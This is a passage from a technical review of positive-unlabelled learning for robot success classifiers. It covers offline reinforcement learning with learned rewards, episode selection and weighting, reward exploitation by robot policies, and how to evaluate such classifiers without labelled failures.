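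For four of the study's nine control problems, the researchers doubled the log by adding episodes from poor policies. The next table gives the scores before and after, out of a possible 1,000.

| Task | PU version, original | PU version, poor data added | Cloning whole log, original | Cloning whole log, poor data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, turn (hard) | 406 | 446 | 250 | 200 |
| Fish, swim | 518 | 448 | 458 | 349 |
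| Humanoid, run | 349 | 254 | 296 | 217 |
| Walker, walk | 829 | 836 | 396 | 248 |

The PU version kept its lead on all four and lost nothing on two, which suggests that CRR used the scores to filter out poor actions. The humanoid is an exception, because the PU version lost about as large a share of its score there as cloning did.

The added episodes also halved the class prior, from about 0.18 to 0.09, while η stayed at 0.5. This made the assumed share more than five times too high, so the good results on the finger and walker tasks are further evidence that the whole procedure can tolerate a wrong η. Another experiment, in which the researchers raised the share of successes used as demonstrations from 10% to 25% and then to 100%, also supports this. With 100%, the unlabelled data contained no successes by the study's own definition, but the PU version did about as well as before. Cloning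 the demonstrations improved with each increase but never matched the PU version.

### Why CRR tolerated a reward on which D4PG failed

Żołna and colleagues also tried an offline version of GAIL that trained its policy with D4PG instead of CRR, and its returns were close to zero. Like CRR, D4PG fits a critic, but it then adjusts the policy's actions in whatever direction raises the critic's value, even when the log contains no similar actions.

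Konyushkova and colleagues compared CRR and D4PG on the four arm tasks. With true rewards, D4PG did reasonably well on two tasks and had some success on the other two, though less than CRR. With a learned reward, CRR stayed close to its results with true rewards, while D4PG failed completely. The researchers' intuitive explanation is that CRR uses rewards only to train the critic. The policy learns from a loss similar to behaviour cloning, so an error in the reward can change which recorded actions it copies but can't make it produce new ones.

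CRR's protection against scoring errors depends on what the log contains. In the hidden-blocks example, if no recorded episode hides the blocks, CRR has no such actions to copy, but D4PG may find them by following the critic's errors outside the data. If the log contains five such episodes, CRR can copy them too.

The comparison doesn't show that D4PG needs true rewards, because it used a single learned reward and D4PG was already the weaker method on these logs. Konyushkova and colleagues say the question needs further study. Cabi and colleagues had earlier trained successful robot policies with D4PG and a learned reward, but people had annotated and corrected that reward model over several rounds.

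### When flat labels are enough

Flat labels did almost as well as the true rewards on the box task but very badly on sliding. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) explains how such labels can work. Its method, RISE, gives a reward of 0 to recordings that aren't demonstrations, but they are still useful because the critic also learns from them where each action leads.

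With γ = 0.99, a state from which the robot can keep following demonstrations is worth up to 100. A state 20 steps away is worth up to 82, and one 100 steps away up to 37. The critic therefore assigns higher values to actions that lead back to familiar states quickly. The policy can copy the demonstrator from there, and no part of the system has to recognise a finished task.

For this to work, the other data must connect with the demonstrations, but two camera images are practically never identical. Huang and colleagues started from IDQL, an offline method that samples several actions from a model of the recorded ones and takes the one with the highest critic score. They found that the model of recorded actions was too narrow, often omitting the action that would connect one recording to another. RISE widens it by penalising abrupt changes in the policy between similar states, and by adding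 actions from recordings whose images have similar features in a pretrained vision model.

The table shows success rates in per cent for some of the tasks. The additional data were undirected movements that covered many starting positions in the first three rows, and poor or failed attempts in the last two.

| Task | Cloning, demonstrations | Cloning, all data | IDQL, flat labels | RISE, flat labels |
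|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece assembly (simulated) | 14.7 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 70.7 |
| Lampshade (real robot) | 17.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Cloth folding (real robot) | 0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Square peg (simulated) | 8.0 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| One table leg (real robot) | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

Two other offline methods, given the same kind of labels, never succeeded on the three real-robot tasks. Flat labels are therefore enough only if the policy-learning method can connect the recordings. The additional data also consisted mostly of play and failures, for which 0 is nearly the right label. The study doesn't test flat labels on a log with many hidden successes, where PU learning should help most.

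*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had earlier studied a related method, in which a small part of the data has true rewards for each step and all the unlabelled steps get 0. Every error is then an underestimate, so in the inequality above, the bracket for overrating the learned policy cannot be positive. Zero labels can keep the policy from learning a good behaviour, but they can't make a bad one look better than it is. A learned reward can do both, and Yu and colleagues argue that policies will exploit its overestimates.

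Zero labels preserve the ranking if the labelled and unlabelled steps follow the same distribution. In the invented log, rewarding only the 40 labelled successes is like using a classifier with a recall of one in seven and no false positives. Flat labels lack this guarantee because they also reward the steps in a demonstration before the task is finished.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a one-legged hopper and on a four-legged robot in a maze. The policies trained on both the labelled data and large unlabelled logs. The hopper rows list the policies that produced the labelled and unlabelled data, and higher scores are better.

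| Task | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Learned reward | True rewards for all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0 | 50.2 |
| Hopper, expert and random | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, expert and mediocre | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| Hopper, mediocre and random | 28.7 | 9.9 | – | 38.9 |

Zero labels did harm in the last two rows, for different reasons. With expert and mediocre data, true rewards did no better than zero labels, so the extra data itself must have caused the harm. With mediocre and random data, true rewards raised the score to 38.9 while zero labels lowered it to 9.9, so the labels caused the drop. On ten manipulation tasks with camera images, zero labels raised average success from 60.8% to 67.3%, about the same as with true rewards.

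The learned rewards in this study were weak baselines. One kind of model was trained only on the small labelled set, and two others treated all unlabelled data as negatives. None used the PU loss. The results are a good reason to include zero labels in any comparison, but they don't show that zero labels beat a PU classifier.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline learning can succeed even when the rewards contain no information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true rewards. On many standard datasets, the policies still did well, and a few did better than those trained on the true rewards.

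Their explanation is that offline methods assume the worst about what happens outside the recorded data, so they avoid actions that could lead there. In many datasets, a policy can stay inside the data for a long time only by doing the task well. For example, recordings of the hopper stop when it falls over, so long recordings show a hopper that stays upright. A policy trained only to remain in familiar states therefore learns to hop without falling.

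Manipulation data can have the same property. Li and colleagues generated 110 episodes for each of 15 simulated tasks, 10 from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with random noise. Failed episodes stopped at 500 steps, but training treated a success as if the robot could stay at the goal forever. When trained with wrong rewards, the two most cautious methods generally matched or beat behaviour cloning. Random and negated rewards favoured the failed episodes, which collected reward for longer, so the policies must have relied on the difference in how episodes ended.

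The effect disappears when all episodes have the same length or when the data contain many different ways to stay in familiar states. On a simulated running task where every episode lasted exactly 1,000 steps, policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. Policies trained on varied data also depended more on good rewards. A robot log filled by several people, scripts and policies is likely to be varied in this way.

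Li and colleagues suggest training with wrong rewards as a routine control to measure how much of a result comes from the data alone. Neither of the 2020 studies of learned rewards for the Jaco arm reports such a control. In the study by Żołna and colleagues, cloning the whole log is a rough substitute, because all episodes had 400 steps and CRR's critic would barely distinguish between recorded actions if the reward were the same everywhere. The average return was 154 with cloning and 259 with PU rewards, so the scores did contribute information. The missing control matters more for the results of Konyushkova and colleagues, whose episodes ended soon after a success.

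### When the policy gathers new data

A fixed log limits which scoring errors a policy can exploit, but a policy that collects its own episodes can find and repeat errors that no recording contains.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) examines this on real and simulated robots, with video-language models as the only source of reward. For each task, it compares the reward model's estimate of success with the policy's true success. With rewards from GPT-5 and versions of Gemini, many of the failed policies reliably produced high predicted progress while their true success stayed near zero. Some had learned to place objects or the camera so that the model predicted success with high confidence, much as Xu and Denil's stacking policy had done in simulation. When SOLE-R1's own reward model failed, its predictions more often stayed low and gave the policy no useful signal.

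*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google trained on robotics data. The model gave 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and all 5 to another that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there.

A policy can also get better at the task while getting better at exploiting the reward. When Luo and colleagues used the reward model Robometer to train policies to open the middle drawer, the policies succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. Wrong openings were 9.2 percentage points more frequent than with the true reward (p = 0.008). A rising success rate can therefore hide increasing exploitation of the reward. Policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards without this flaw, so the wrong openings don't simply come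 from training for too long. This also means that keeping a policy close to its starting behaviour may not prevent them if that behaviour already includes opening the wrong drawer.

A stricter threshold is a common precaution. In *VLAW* (2026), a fine-tuned vision-language model produced too many false positives when prompted for a yes or no. Counting an episode as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 greatly reduced them in a test on 40 hand-labelled episodes. This helps with doubtful cases, but a policy that scores 0.95 by hiding the blocks would still pass.

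*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, proposes scoring each policy's episodes a second time with reward models that played no part in its training. A policy that has really improved should score well both times. The survey also notes that, so far, the evidence that a reward model resists exploitation comes from the model's own authors. The check could still miss errors that all the models share, such as counting any open drawer as a success.

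PU learning can partly correct these errors without new labels. If the new episodes are added to the unlabelled data, frames that hide the blocks become common there but remain absent from the demonstrations, so retraining lowers their scores. Retraining also lowers the scores of successes that the policy reaches in a way no demonstrator used. Each batch of new episodes also requires a new estimate of η.

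Huang and colleagues instead sorted each new episode by its outcome, adding successes to the demonstrations and failures to the other data. After two rounds, the success rate rose from 26.3% to 49.0% on piece assembly and from 20% to 60% on the lampshade. On a real robot, sorting episodes this way usually requires a person to judge each one, but it also produces labelled failures, which the PU loss was designed not to need.

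## Using the classifier to select or weight episodes

A classifier's scores can also decide which recorded behaviour the policy copies, which requires neither rewards nor a critic. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, describe the general form, in which training maximises the average over the log of

w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

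CRR has this form and computes the weight w from its critic. If w is instead 1 for episodes that the classifier scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, the policy learns to imitate only the selected episodes.

### What a false positive costs

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the hidden successes in the invented log and accepts 5% of the failures. It selects 216 successes and 36 failures. Adding the 40 demonstrations gives the policy 292 episodes to copy, of which 12% are failures. Cloning tends to reproduce behaviours about as often as they occur in its training data, so this policy would fail about 12% of the time even if it copied perfectly. Reward maximisation can do better with the same classifier, because random errors don't change which behaviour scores highest on average.

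The comparison reverses when the errors come from one behaviour. In the five failures where the gripper hides the blocks, the classifier gives a score of 0.95. If it makes no other errors, the policy copies 285 episodes, including these five, and hides the blocks in fewer than 2% of its attempts. A policy that maximises the score would hide them every time, because real stacking scores only 0.90.

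Selection also works less well when successes are rare. If only 10 of the 960 unlabelled episodes had succeeded, the first classifier would select about 9 successes and 48 failures. Selection would also discard the useful parts of failed episodes, which CRR could still copy.

Reward maximisation can also cause problems even when the classifier's scores are exact. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imitating the Imperfect* that the policy may concentrate on a few highly scored observations and actions instead of reproducing all of the good behaviour.

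### PU behaviour cloning

*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) selects episodes with a classifier that takes both observations and actions as input. The method starts from a small seed set of episodes from an expert and a large log of episodes of mixed quality.

1. Make negative examples by pairing observations with actions that don't belong to them. Each part comes from the seed set, the log or a random number generator, but never both from the seed set or both from the log.
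2. Train three classifiers with the ordinary logistic loss, each on a different random sample of the positives and its own made-up negatives.
3. Score every observation–action pair in the log with each classifier, and average the scores over each episode.
4. Plot a histogram of the episode scores, fit a smooth curve to it and place the threshold at the rightmost dip.
5. Select each episode that at least two of the three classifiers place above the threshold.
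6. Use the selected episodes as the new positives and repeat until fewer than about 2% of the episodes change. Then clone the selected set.

Made-up negatives avoid two of the difficulties described so far. No recorded pair is labelled negative, so the classifiers can't memorise hidden positives as negatives. The loss also doesn't need an estimate of α, although the threshold in step 4 serves a similar purpose.

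However, training on mismatched pairs of observations and actions only teaches a classifier to recognise which actions the expert would take in a given situation. A mismatched pair is a reasonable example of what the expert would not do, but a poor example of failure. When a robot drops a block, every action before the drop may suit its observation.

The main test used recordings from the TriFinger, a three-fingered robot that pushes a cube to a target or lifts it and holds it there. Wang and colleagues had won a 2022 competition on this robot with an earlier version of the filter. The organisers later revealed which policy had produced each episode, so the researchers could check the filter's selections. The next table shows the filter's progress on one lifting log, with a seed set of about ten episodes.

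| Round | Selected from the expert's 1,198 episodes | Selected from the other 1,197 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,005 | 97 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 37 |
| 4 | 1,194 | 9 |

The first round finds only a sixth of the expert's episodes but makes few mistakes, so the second round has a much larger set to learn from. Each round's selection replaces the previous one, so later rounds can also remove wrong choices.

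Training on the real robot's lifting task collapsed when the researchers classified single pairs instead of whole episodes, or when they fixed the threshold at 0.5. Using one classifier instead of three reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 92.8%. Shrinking the seed set from 0.4% to 0.1% of the log made training collapse on three of the six datasets tested. The threshold also depends on the histogram having two separate peaks, which a log from many people and policies may not produce.

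### The comparison with the PU losses

The method identified the expert's episodes with an average accuracy of 99.6% over four groups of tasks, compared with 89.7% for the unbiased PU loss and 88.3% for the non-negative PU loss. The gap was largest for lifting on the real robot, where the accuracies were 99.2%, 69.4% and 64.8%, respectively. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to weaknesses of the PU losses on complicated data, but the comparison has a serious flaw.

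They ran both PU losses with an assumed share η of 0.4%, which is the size of the seed set relative to the log. But η should be the expert's share of the unlabelled episodes, which is about 50% in the lifting log above. At 0.4%, the demonstrations have almost no influence on training. Recognising the expert perfectly would lower the unbiased loss by only 0.003 compared with giving every episode the same score, whereas the reduction would be 0.69 with η at 0.5.

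The PU baselines received the episode averages, the adaptive threshold and the three classifiers, but the paper doesn't list repetition among the techniques they were given. In the lifting log above, the new method itself was only 58% accurate after one round. The printed formulas for the baselines also put the made-up negatives where the unlabelled data should be, which may be a misprint. The experiment shows that the new method works very well on these logs, but it gives little evidence of how a PU loss with a sensible η would have done.

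Policy scores are a fairer test of the whole procedure. The table gives normalised scores averaged over three training runs. "Top half" means cloning the half of the episodes with the highest recorded returns. DWBC is the weighting method of Xu and colleagues.

| Data | Cloning, all | Cloning, top half | CRR | DWBC | PU behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, real robot | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
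| Pushing, real robot | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, expert and weak policy | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Humanoid, two experts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

PU behaviour cloning had the highest average and came first on seven of the 12 datasets. Where good and bad episodes differed clearly in return, cloning the top half did as well or better.

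The low CRR scores are weak evidence against learning from rewards. On recordings from a single humanoid expert, plain cloning scored 0.87 and CRR scored 0.23. CRR is a filtered form of cloning, so a gap that large on uniformly good data suggests that CRR's settings were poor. CRR was also trained on recorded rewards, so the study never compares using PU learning to select episodes with using it to supply rewards.

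### "The same expert" is not "success"

Wang and colleagues define a positive example as one that the target expert recorded, so the expert's failed attempts count as positive and anyone else's successes count as negative. For the TriFinger, they used the top 0.4% of episodes by return as seeds, assuming that these came from the expert. Choosing the seeds this way required rewards, although the classifier itself did not use them. A laboratory without rewards would need a few recordings from the expert instead.

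The datasets with two experts show how much the definition of success matters. The two humanoid policies had average returns of 5,725 and 5,330 and contributed equal amounts of data, but only the first was the target. The classifier distinguished them with 99.7% accuracy, so it rejected nearly all the episodes from a policy that was almost as good. If episodes from both experts counted as successes, its accuracy would be only about 50%.

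Rejecting the second expert helped cloning. Cloning the selected episodes scored 0.85, compared with 0.69 for cloning both humanoid experts. A network trained to predict one action per observation tends to average conflicting examples, so if one person passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, it may steer into the obstacle. A policy network that can represent several distinct actions would gain less from rejecting the second expert.

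If the same classifier were used to provide rewards, it would reward the demonstrator's quirks. It would also select very few episodes from a log where a person recorded all the demonstrations and policies recorded everything else, because the policies don't move like the person, even in their 240 successful episodes.

Weighting episodes by how closely they resemble the expert's has the same limitation. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) observes that these weights are small for good behaviour outside the expert's usual range, so the policy learns mostly from the few expert recordings. The paper proposes weighting actions by their estimated advantage over the current policy, regardless of who took them.

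Pan and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which demonstrator recorded each observation and action, then use its output to estimate both how skilled each person is and how good each action is. Actions typical of the more skilled people get high scores. One correct example from an expert can be enough to determine which of the two inferred kinds of behaviour is good. The model assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same good and bad behaviour and differ only in the proportions. When people have personal styles, the classifier can identify them by style without learning anything about quality.

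### Weights that depend on the policy

Xu and colleagues weight every recorded action instead of selecting episodes. Their method, discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC), trains the classifier with the unbiased PU loss and gives it an unusual extra input, log π(a | s), which is the log-probability of the recorded action under the current policy.

Giving the classifier the policy's action probabilities as an extra input helps when the labelled and unlabelled data show different parts of the task. Suppose the demonstrations contain only the ends of expert episodes, while the unlabelled data contain the beginnings of both expert and poor episodes. All the beginnings look alike, and none resembles the demonstrations. But if the policy has learned to act somewhat like the expert, it will give the expert's actions a higher probability, which can help the classifier tell the expert beginnings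 from the poor ones.

With d for the classifier's output, the weights in the cloning objective are

- 1/(1 − d) for unlabelled actions
- λ − η/(d(1 − d)) for demonstrated actions, where λ is a constant that the user chooses

Xu and colleagues derive these weights by having the policy increase the classifier's loss, so that the classifier learns to handle difficult cases. The derivation omits a factor for how strongly d responds to the policy's probability. This factor can vary between actions, so the formula is better regarded as a heuristic than as an optimum.

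The method keeps d between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weight of an unlabelled action stays between 1.1 and 10. In the invented log, even with a perfect classifier, the failures would therefore keep a quarter of the total weight on unlabelled episodes, compared with three quarters in ordinary cloning. The limits on d also prevent a single false positive from dominating. Without them, the second weight, which applies to the demonstrations, could fall below zero and train the policy away from what the expert did.

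*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) argues that, with the extra input, the classifier is no longer guaranteed to estimate how the data are distributed. In its experiments, DWBC did well on only one of two kinds of mixed data, while a simpler weighting based on observations and actions did well on both. The extra input might also reinforce mistakes, because a policy that has copied a bad action gives that action a higher probability.

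Xu and colleagues compared DWBC with cloning, the reward-learning method of Żołna and colleagues, and other methods on 36 simulated datasets with numerical states. In 24 of the datasets, a few expert episodes were hidden among 1,000 random or poor ones. DWBC scored highest on 21 of these, including one tie. The most extreme test with a one-legged hopper had one labelled expert episode and nine more hidden in the log. Cloning the labelled episode scored 24, and DWBC scored 87.

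The other 12 datasets contained episodes at many levels of quality. DWBC came first on five of them and reward learning on four. Weighting therefore has a clear advantage when the log divides into excellent and useless episodes, but little advantage when most episodes are in between. This is probably because a critic can pick out good actions from mediocre episodes.

Weighting is much faster than reward learning, though. For 500,000 training steps, DWBC took 1 hour 44 minutes, reward learning took 8 hours 40 minutes, and cloning took 52 minutes.

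Several later methods build on DWBC. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds a learned model of how actions change the state. In the version for mixed logs, a PU classifier scores both the recorded actions and those generated with this model. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts DWBC for logs with some known bad episodes. It trains one PU classifier on the good examples and another on the bad ones, then uses the difference between their scores. This would be a natural way to use the failed attempts that a person records along with the successful ones.

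Yoon and Seo use their regularised classifier to weight actions for cloning. The weight is d/(1 − d), where d is the classifier's output. It grows without limit as d approaches 1, so an overconfident classifier can give a few actions very large weights. They tested the policies on four simulated walking and running tasks with different levels of random noise in the observations. Without noise, their method was no better than cloning. With the strongest noise, it scored 62 on the hopper task, compared with 10 for cloning and 54 for the best competing method.

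None of the three baselines in that test weights extra recordings with an unregularised classifier, so the gain could come from the extra recordings, which covered many more situations, rather than the regulariser.

### Safe negatives and weights that look ahead

*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* uses low-scoring episodes as failures and calls them "safe" negatives. It doesn't pick safe positives in the same way, because an episode with one useful stretch may still have a low average score.

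In its experiments, the safe negatives are the lowest-scoring 80% of the recordings. In the invented log, that would be 768 of the 960 episodes. Only 720 failed, so at least 48 successes would be mislabelled as negatives. The right cut-off therefore depends on α, as η does, and a laboratory whose policies often succeed would need a lower one.

The weight of an action depends on what follows it in the same recording. With c for the second classifier's output, the weight at step i is

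W = Σ γʲ · [c(sᵢ₊ⱼ) / (1 − c(sᵢ₊ⱼ))]^1.25, summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

After the recording ends, the sum continues with the last state repeated. With the paper's γ of 0.998, the last state of a 400-frame episode supplies about 45% of the first action's weight if all frames score the same. An early reach therefore gets a high weight if the episode ends with a finished stack, even if it looks like any other reach. But a wrongly high score on the last frame raises the weight of the entire episode.

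This sum partly replaces a critic without any learning. A critic can also combine parts of different episodes, such as a good grasp from one and a good placement from another, while the sum uses only one recording. But the sum can't diverge. In the paper's tests, which deleted up to half of the steps from logs of random and expert movement, methods that learn a value function often collapsed, while the weighted sum remained largely stable. The demonstrations don't need recorded actions, because the classifier uses only states.

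### Choosing which goals to practise

*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* uses PU scores to choose training examples for a policy that receives a goal, such as a target position for an object. Offline training often pairs recorded actions with goals from other episodes to teach the policy to reach more goals. In many of these pairs, the goal can't be reached, and a policy that must stay close to recorded actions then learns to copy actions that don't lead to the goal.

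The labels need no manual annotation. Combining a state with one reached later in the same episode gives a positive example, because the later state was reachable from the earlier one. Combinations with random goals are unlabelled. A simple classifier, trained with the non-negative loss and η = 0.5, turns the critic's value for each combination into a reachability score C between 0 and 1. Training then samples combinations in proportion to e^C.

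The method is designed to allow false positives, since missing a reachable goal is worse than practising an unreachable one. The formula limits their effect, because no combination can be more than 2.7 times as likely as any other. The reward is also determined by a distance measurement, so the score doesn't affect it.

In simulation, resampling raised the score for turning a block in a robot hand from 32.8 to 49.4, averaged over ten runs. The paper concludes that the benefit shrinks when the log contains few expert episodes, but its results differ by task. When the expert share fell from a half to a tenth, the gain on turning the block disappeared, while the gain on pushing an object grew from 6 points to 24. Unlike the other methods in this section, this one needs a critic, and its scores are unreliable if the critic is.

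### Replacing old actions

All these methods assume that the log contains actions worth copying. SeRA, the method in *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026), keeps the old observations and replaces the actions. It is for robots that a person watches and corrects during operation. The corrections improve the policy, so a later version may choose a better action in a situation that an earlier one handled badly.

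SeRA runs later versions of the policy on each old observation. If at least ten versions are available and their actions are close together, it uses the latest version's action as a new label. Since all the versions may share a mistake, SeRA allows any action that is no further from the new label than the old action was.

On a real robot, the task was to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl. Each method had 20 trials and used the same human corrections. SeRA succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 40% for training only on complete sequences of corrections. Part of this gain came from using incomplete sequences, which raised success to 60% without any new labels. The remaining difference is four trials out of 20, which could easily be chance, but new labels also helped on nearly all the simulated tasks where there was room to improve.

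One baseline copied the robot's own actions only from episodes that had truly succeeded, as a perfect success classifier would allow. In simulation, it did worse than ignoring all of the robot's actions in eight of ten comparisons, although one of these differences was negligible. Li and colleagues suggest that successful episodes still contain poor actions. But the policies in these tests already had many corrections from an optimal simulated teacher, so mediocre successes had little to add. The same successes could be far more useful to a policy with only 40 demonstrations.

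New labels can also make the policy much worse. When the researchers accepted every label without checking for agreement, success on a simulated three-part assembly task fell from 98.9% to 9.5%. When they required the policy to match the accepted labels almost exactly, success fell to 36.3%. SeRA also requires a person to have corrected the robot while it worked. A log of demonstrations and unlabelled episodes has no such corrections, so later versions of the policy may not produce better actions than the recorded ones.

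## Testing a success classifier and comparing it with pretrained video models

Whether a classifier's scores are used as rewards or to select episodes, someone has to choose between several trained versions of it, usually by picking the one that makes the fewest mistakes on held-out data. In a robot log, the only labels that cover all the data come from treating every demonstration as a success and every unlabelled episode as a failure.

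### Why accuracy on flat labels misleads

The table compares three classifiers on the invented log, which has 40 demonstrations, 240 hidden successes and 720 failures. The third classifier detects a lamp that is on only in the demonstrations.

| Episodes the classifier accepts | Agreement with flat labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All successes and no failures | 76% | 100% |
| None | 96% | 72% |
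| Those recorded with the lamp on | 100% | 76% |

The perfect classifier ranks last because it accepts the 240 hidden successes. Holding out data doesn't fix this. A classifier that has memorised its training demonstrations rejects everything in the held-out data, including the demonstrations, so it agrees with 96% of the flat labels, still far more than the perfect classifier does. The lamp detector still agrees with all the flat labels on held-out data.

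### What can be measured without labelled failures

If the held-out demonstrations are a random sample of all successes, the share that the classifier accepts is an estimate of its recall. The pass rate is the share of held-out unlabelled episodes that the classifier accepts. Since α × recall is the share of unlabelled episodes that both succeeded and passed, the share of accepted episodes that really succeeded is

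precision = α × recall / pass rate

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* gives this formula and corrections for other measures. With α = 0.25, a recall of 0.95 and a pass rate of 0.40, the precision is 0.25 × 0.95 / 0.40 = 0.59. In the invented log, this classifier would accept 384 unlabelled episodes, of which 228 succeeded and 156 failed. Its false-positive rate is 156/720, or 22%.

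The estimated precision is proportional to α, so an error in α changes it by the same percentage. If α is 0.20, the precision is 0.48, and if α is 0.30, the precision is 0.71. The cautious bound for best-bin estimation on this log allowed any α from 0.12 to 0.38, which corresponds to a precision between 0.29 and 0.90. But α is the same for every classifier tested on the same episodes, so the classifier with the highest ratio of recall to pass rate has the highest precision whatever α is.

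Recall is also uncertain. If 19 of 20 held-out demonstrations pass, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to nearly 1, and this uncertainty alone puts precision anywhere between 0.47 and 0.62.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Comparing demonstrations with unlabelled episodes gives a lower figure, because a quarter of the comparisons set one success against another. The correction is

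true AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

At α = 0.25, a measured AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.90, and even a perfect classifier should have a measured AUC of only about 0.875. A measured AUC of 0.95 on held-out data is therefore a bad sign, because it suggests that the classifier can tell the demonstrations from the hidden successes.

A calculated precision above 1, which is impossible, is the same warning sign. If the lamp is on in every demonstration and in a tenth of the unlabelled episodes, a lamp detector has an apparent recall of 1 and a pass rate of 0.10, so its calculated precision is 2.5. But a plausible value doesn't rule out a quirk. The earlier detector accepts episodes where the green block is on the left, as it is in every demonstration and a quarter of the unlabelled episodes. Its apparent precision is exactly 1, although only a quarter of the episodes it accepts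 succeeded.

The formulas also assume that every demonstration succeeded. In DeepMind's log, about 15% of the human demonstrations failed. If such failures were left in the data and looked like other failures, the classifier in the example would accept 84% of the demonstrations instead of 95%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance* also corrects for this, but the correction needs the share of failed demonstrations as another input.

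### Metrics and policy returns

Konyushkova and colleagues used the simulator's true reward to label every frame in a sample of unlabelled episodes, because labels for whole episodes can't show how well a classifier finds the individual frames where the task is complete. The sample had 89 episodes for the box task, 101 for insertion, 76 for sliding and 59 for stacking the banana.

Accuracy and recall did not work for choosing a classifier, which the researchers attributed to the imbalance between successful and unsuccessful frames. If 5% of frames show a finished stack, as in the invented log, a classifier that rejects every frame is 95% accurate, and one that accepts every frame has perfect recall. The loss on held-out data was biased because it used the same made-up labels as training.

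They turned to three other measures: precision, the F-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between the two over all cut-offs. For two tasks, they plotted each classifier's scores against the final return of the policy trained on its rewards. All three measures correlated with the return, but it was hard to tell in advance which classifier would produce the best policy. Very high scores reliably meant a good policy, but low scores were less informative. On the insertion task, some versions of Żołna and colleagues' method scored poorly on all three measures and still trained useful policies.

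One would expect a loose relationship, because a rare error can change which behaviour scores highest, while a frequent one may not. The study's policy results also seem to come from the best of the classifiers that won on each measure, so a laboratory that must choose one classifier before running any policy may do somewhat worse.

### Model selection and sampling in published comparisons

Many papers on PU learning avoid the selection problem by tuning their methods on held-out data with labelled negatives, which a real user would not have. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 algorithms on two sets of photographs and two sets of tabular data. They chose each algorithm's settings in three ways: by accuracy on true labels, by an AUC that treats unlabelled examples as negatives, and by a proxy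 for accuracy,

2α × recall + share of unlabelled examples rejected

The proxy equals the true accuracy plus α, so on average it ranks classifiers correctly. For the classifier with a recall of 0.95 and a pass rate of 0.40, the proxy is 0.475 + 0.60 = 1.075, and subtracting α = 0.25 gives a true accuracy of 82.5%. Assuming too high an α gives recall too much weight, which favours classifiers that are too lenient.

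Most algorithms did nearly as well when tuned with the proxy as with true labels. On one task from CIFAR-10, the non-negative PU loss reached 82.0% accuracy with the proxy and 82.4% with true labels. But Holistic-PU fell from 81.8% with true labels to 50.2% with the proxy, no better than chance. A published result that relied on labelled negatives for tuning may therefore be a poor guide to how the method would do on a robot log.

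The proxy AUC doesn't require α, but it tests only the ranking. One algorithm chosen this way had an AUC of 0.93 but an accuracy of 50%, because its scores ranked the examples well but fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The same could happen to a reward classifier with a fixed threshold. Neither proxy penalizes a classifier for relying on quirks of the demonstrations. For example, a classifier that detects a lamp that is on only in the demonstrations gets a perfect proxy AUC and an impossible proxy accuracy of 125%.

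Wang and colleagues also found that many comparisons mishandle how the unlabelled data arose. In some applications, the positives and the unlabelled examples are separate samples. In others, somebody labels a few positives in a single collection and the rest becomes the unlabelled set, which then has a smaller share of positives than the whole collection. The difference is small in the invented log, where successes make up 28% of all episodes and 25% of the unlabelled ones. But if somebody had labelled half of the 280 successes, the unlabelled share would be 16%, and using 28% in the PU loss would be a serious mistake.

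Most benchmarks take the labelled and unlabelled data from a single collection. They also test methods designed for separately drawn samples, and give these methods the share of positives in the whole collection. These methods became less accurate as the number of labelled positives grew, although more labels should help. The remedy is to put the labelled positives back into the unlabelled set when computing the loss on unlabelled data. On two CIFAR-10 tasks, this raised the accuracy of the unbiased PU loss from 80.2% to 85.9% and from 66.2% to 77.2%. The non-negative loss gained about 3.5 points on each task. One of the six corrected methods did slightly worse on the second task, but the drop was smaller than the variation between runs.

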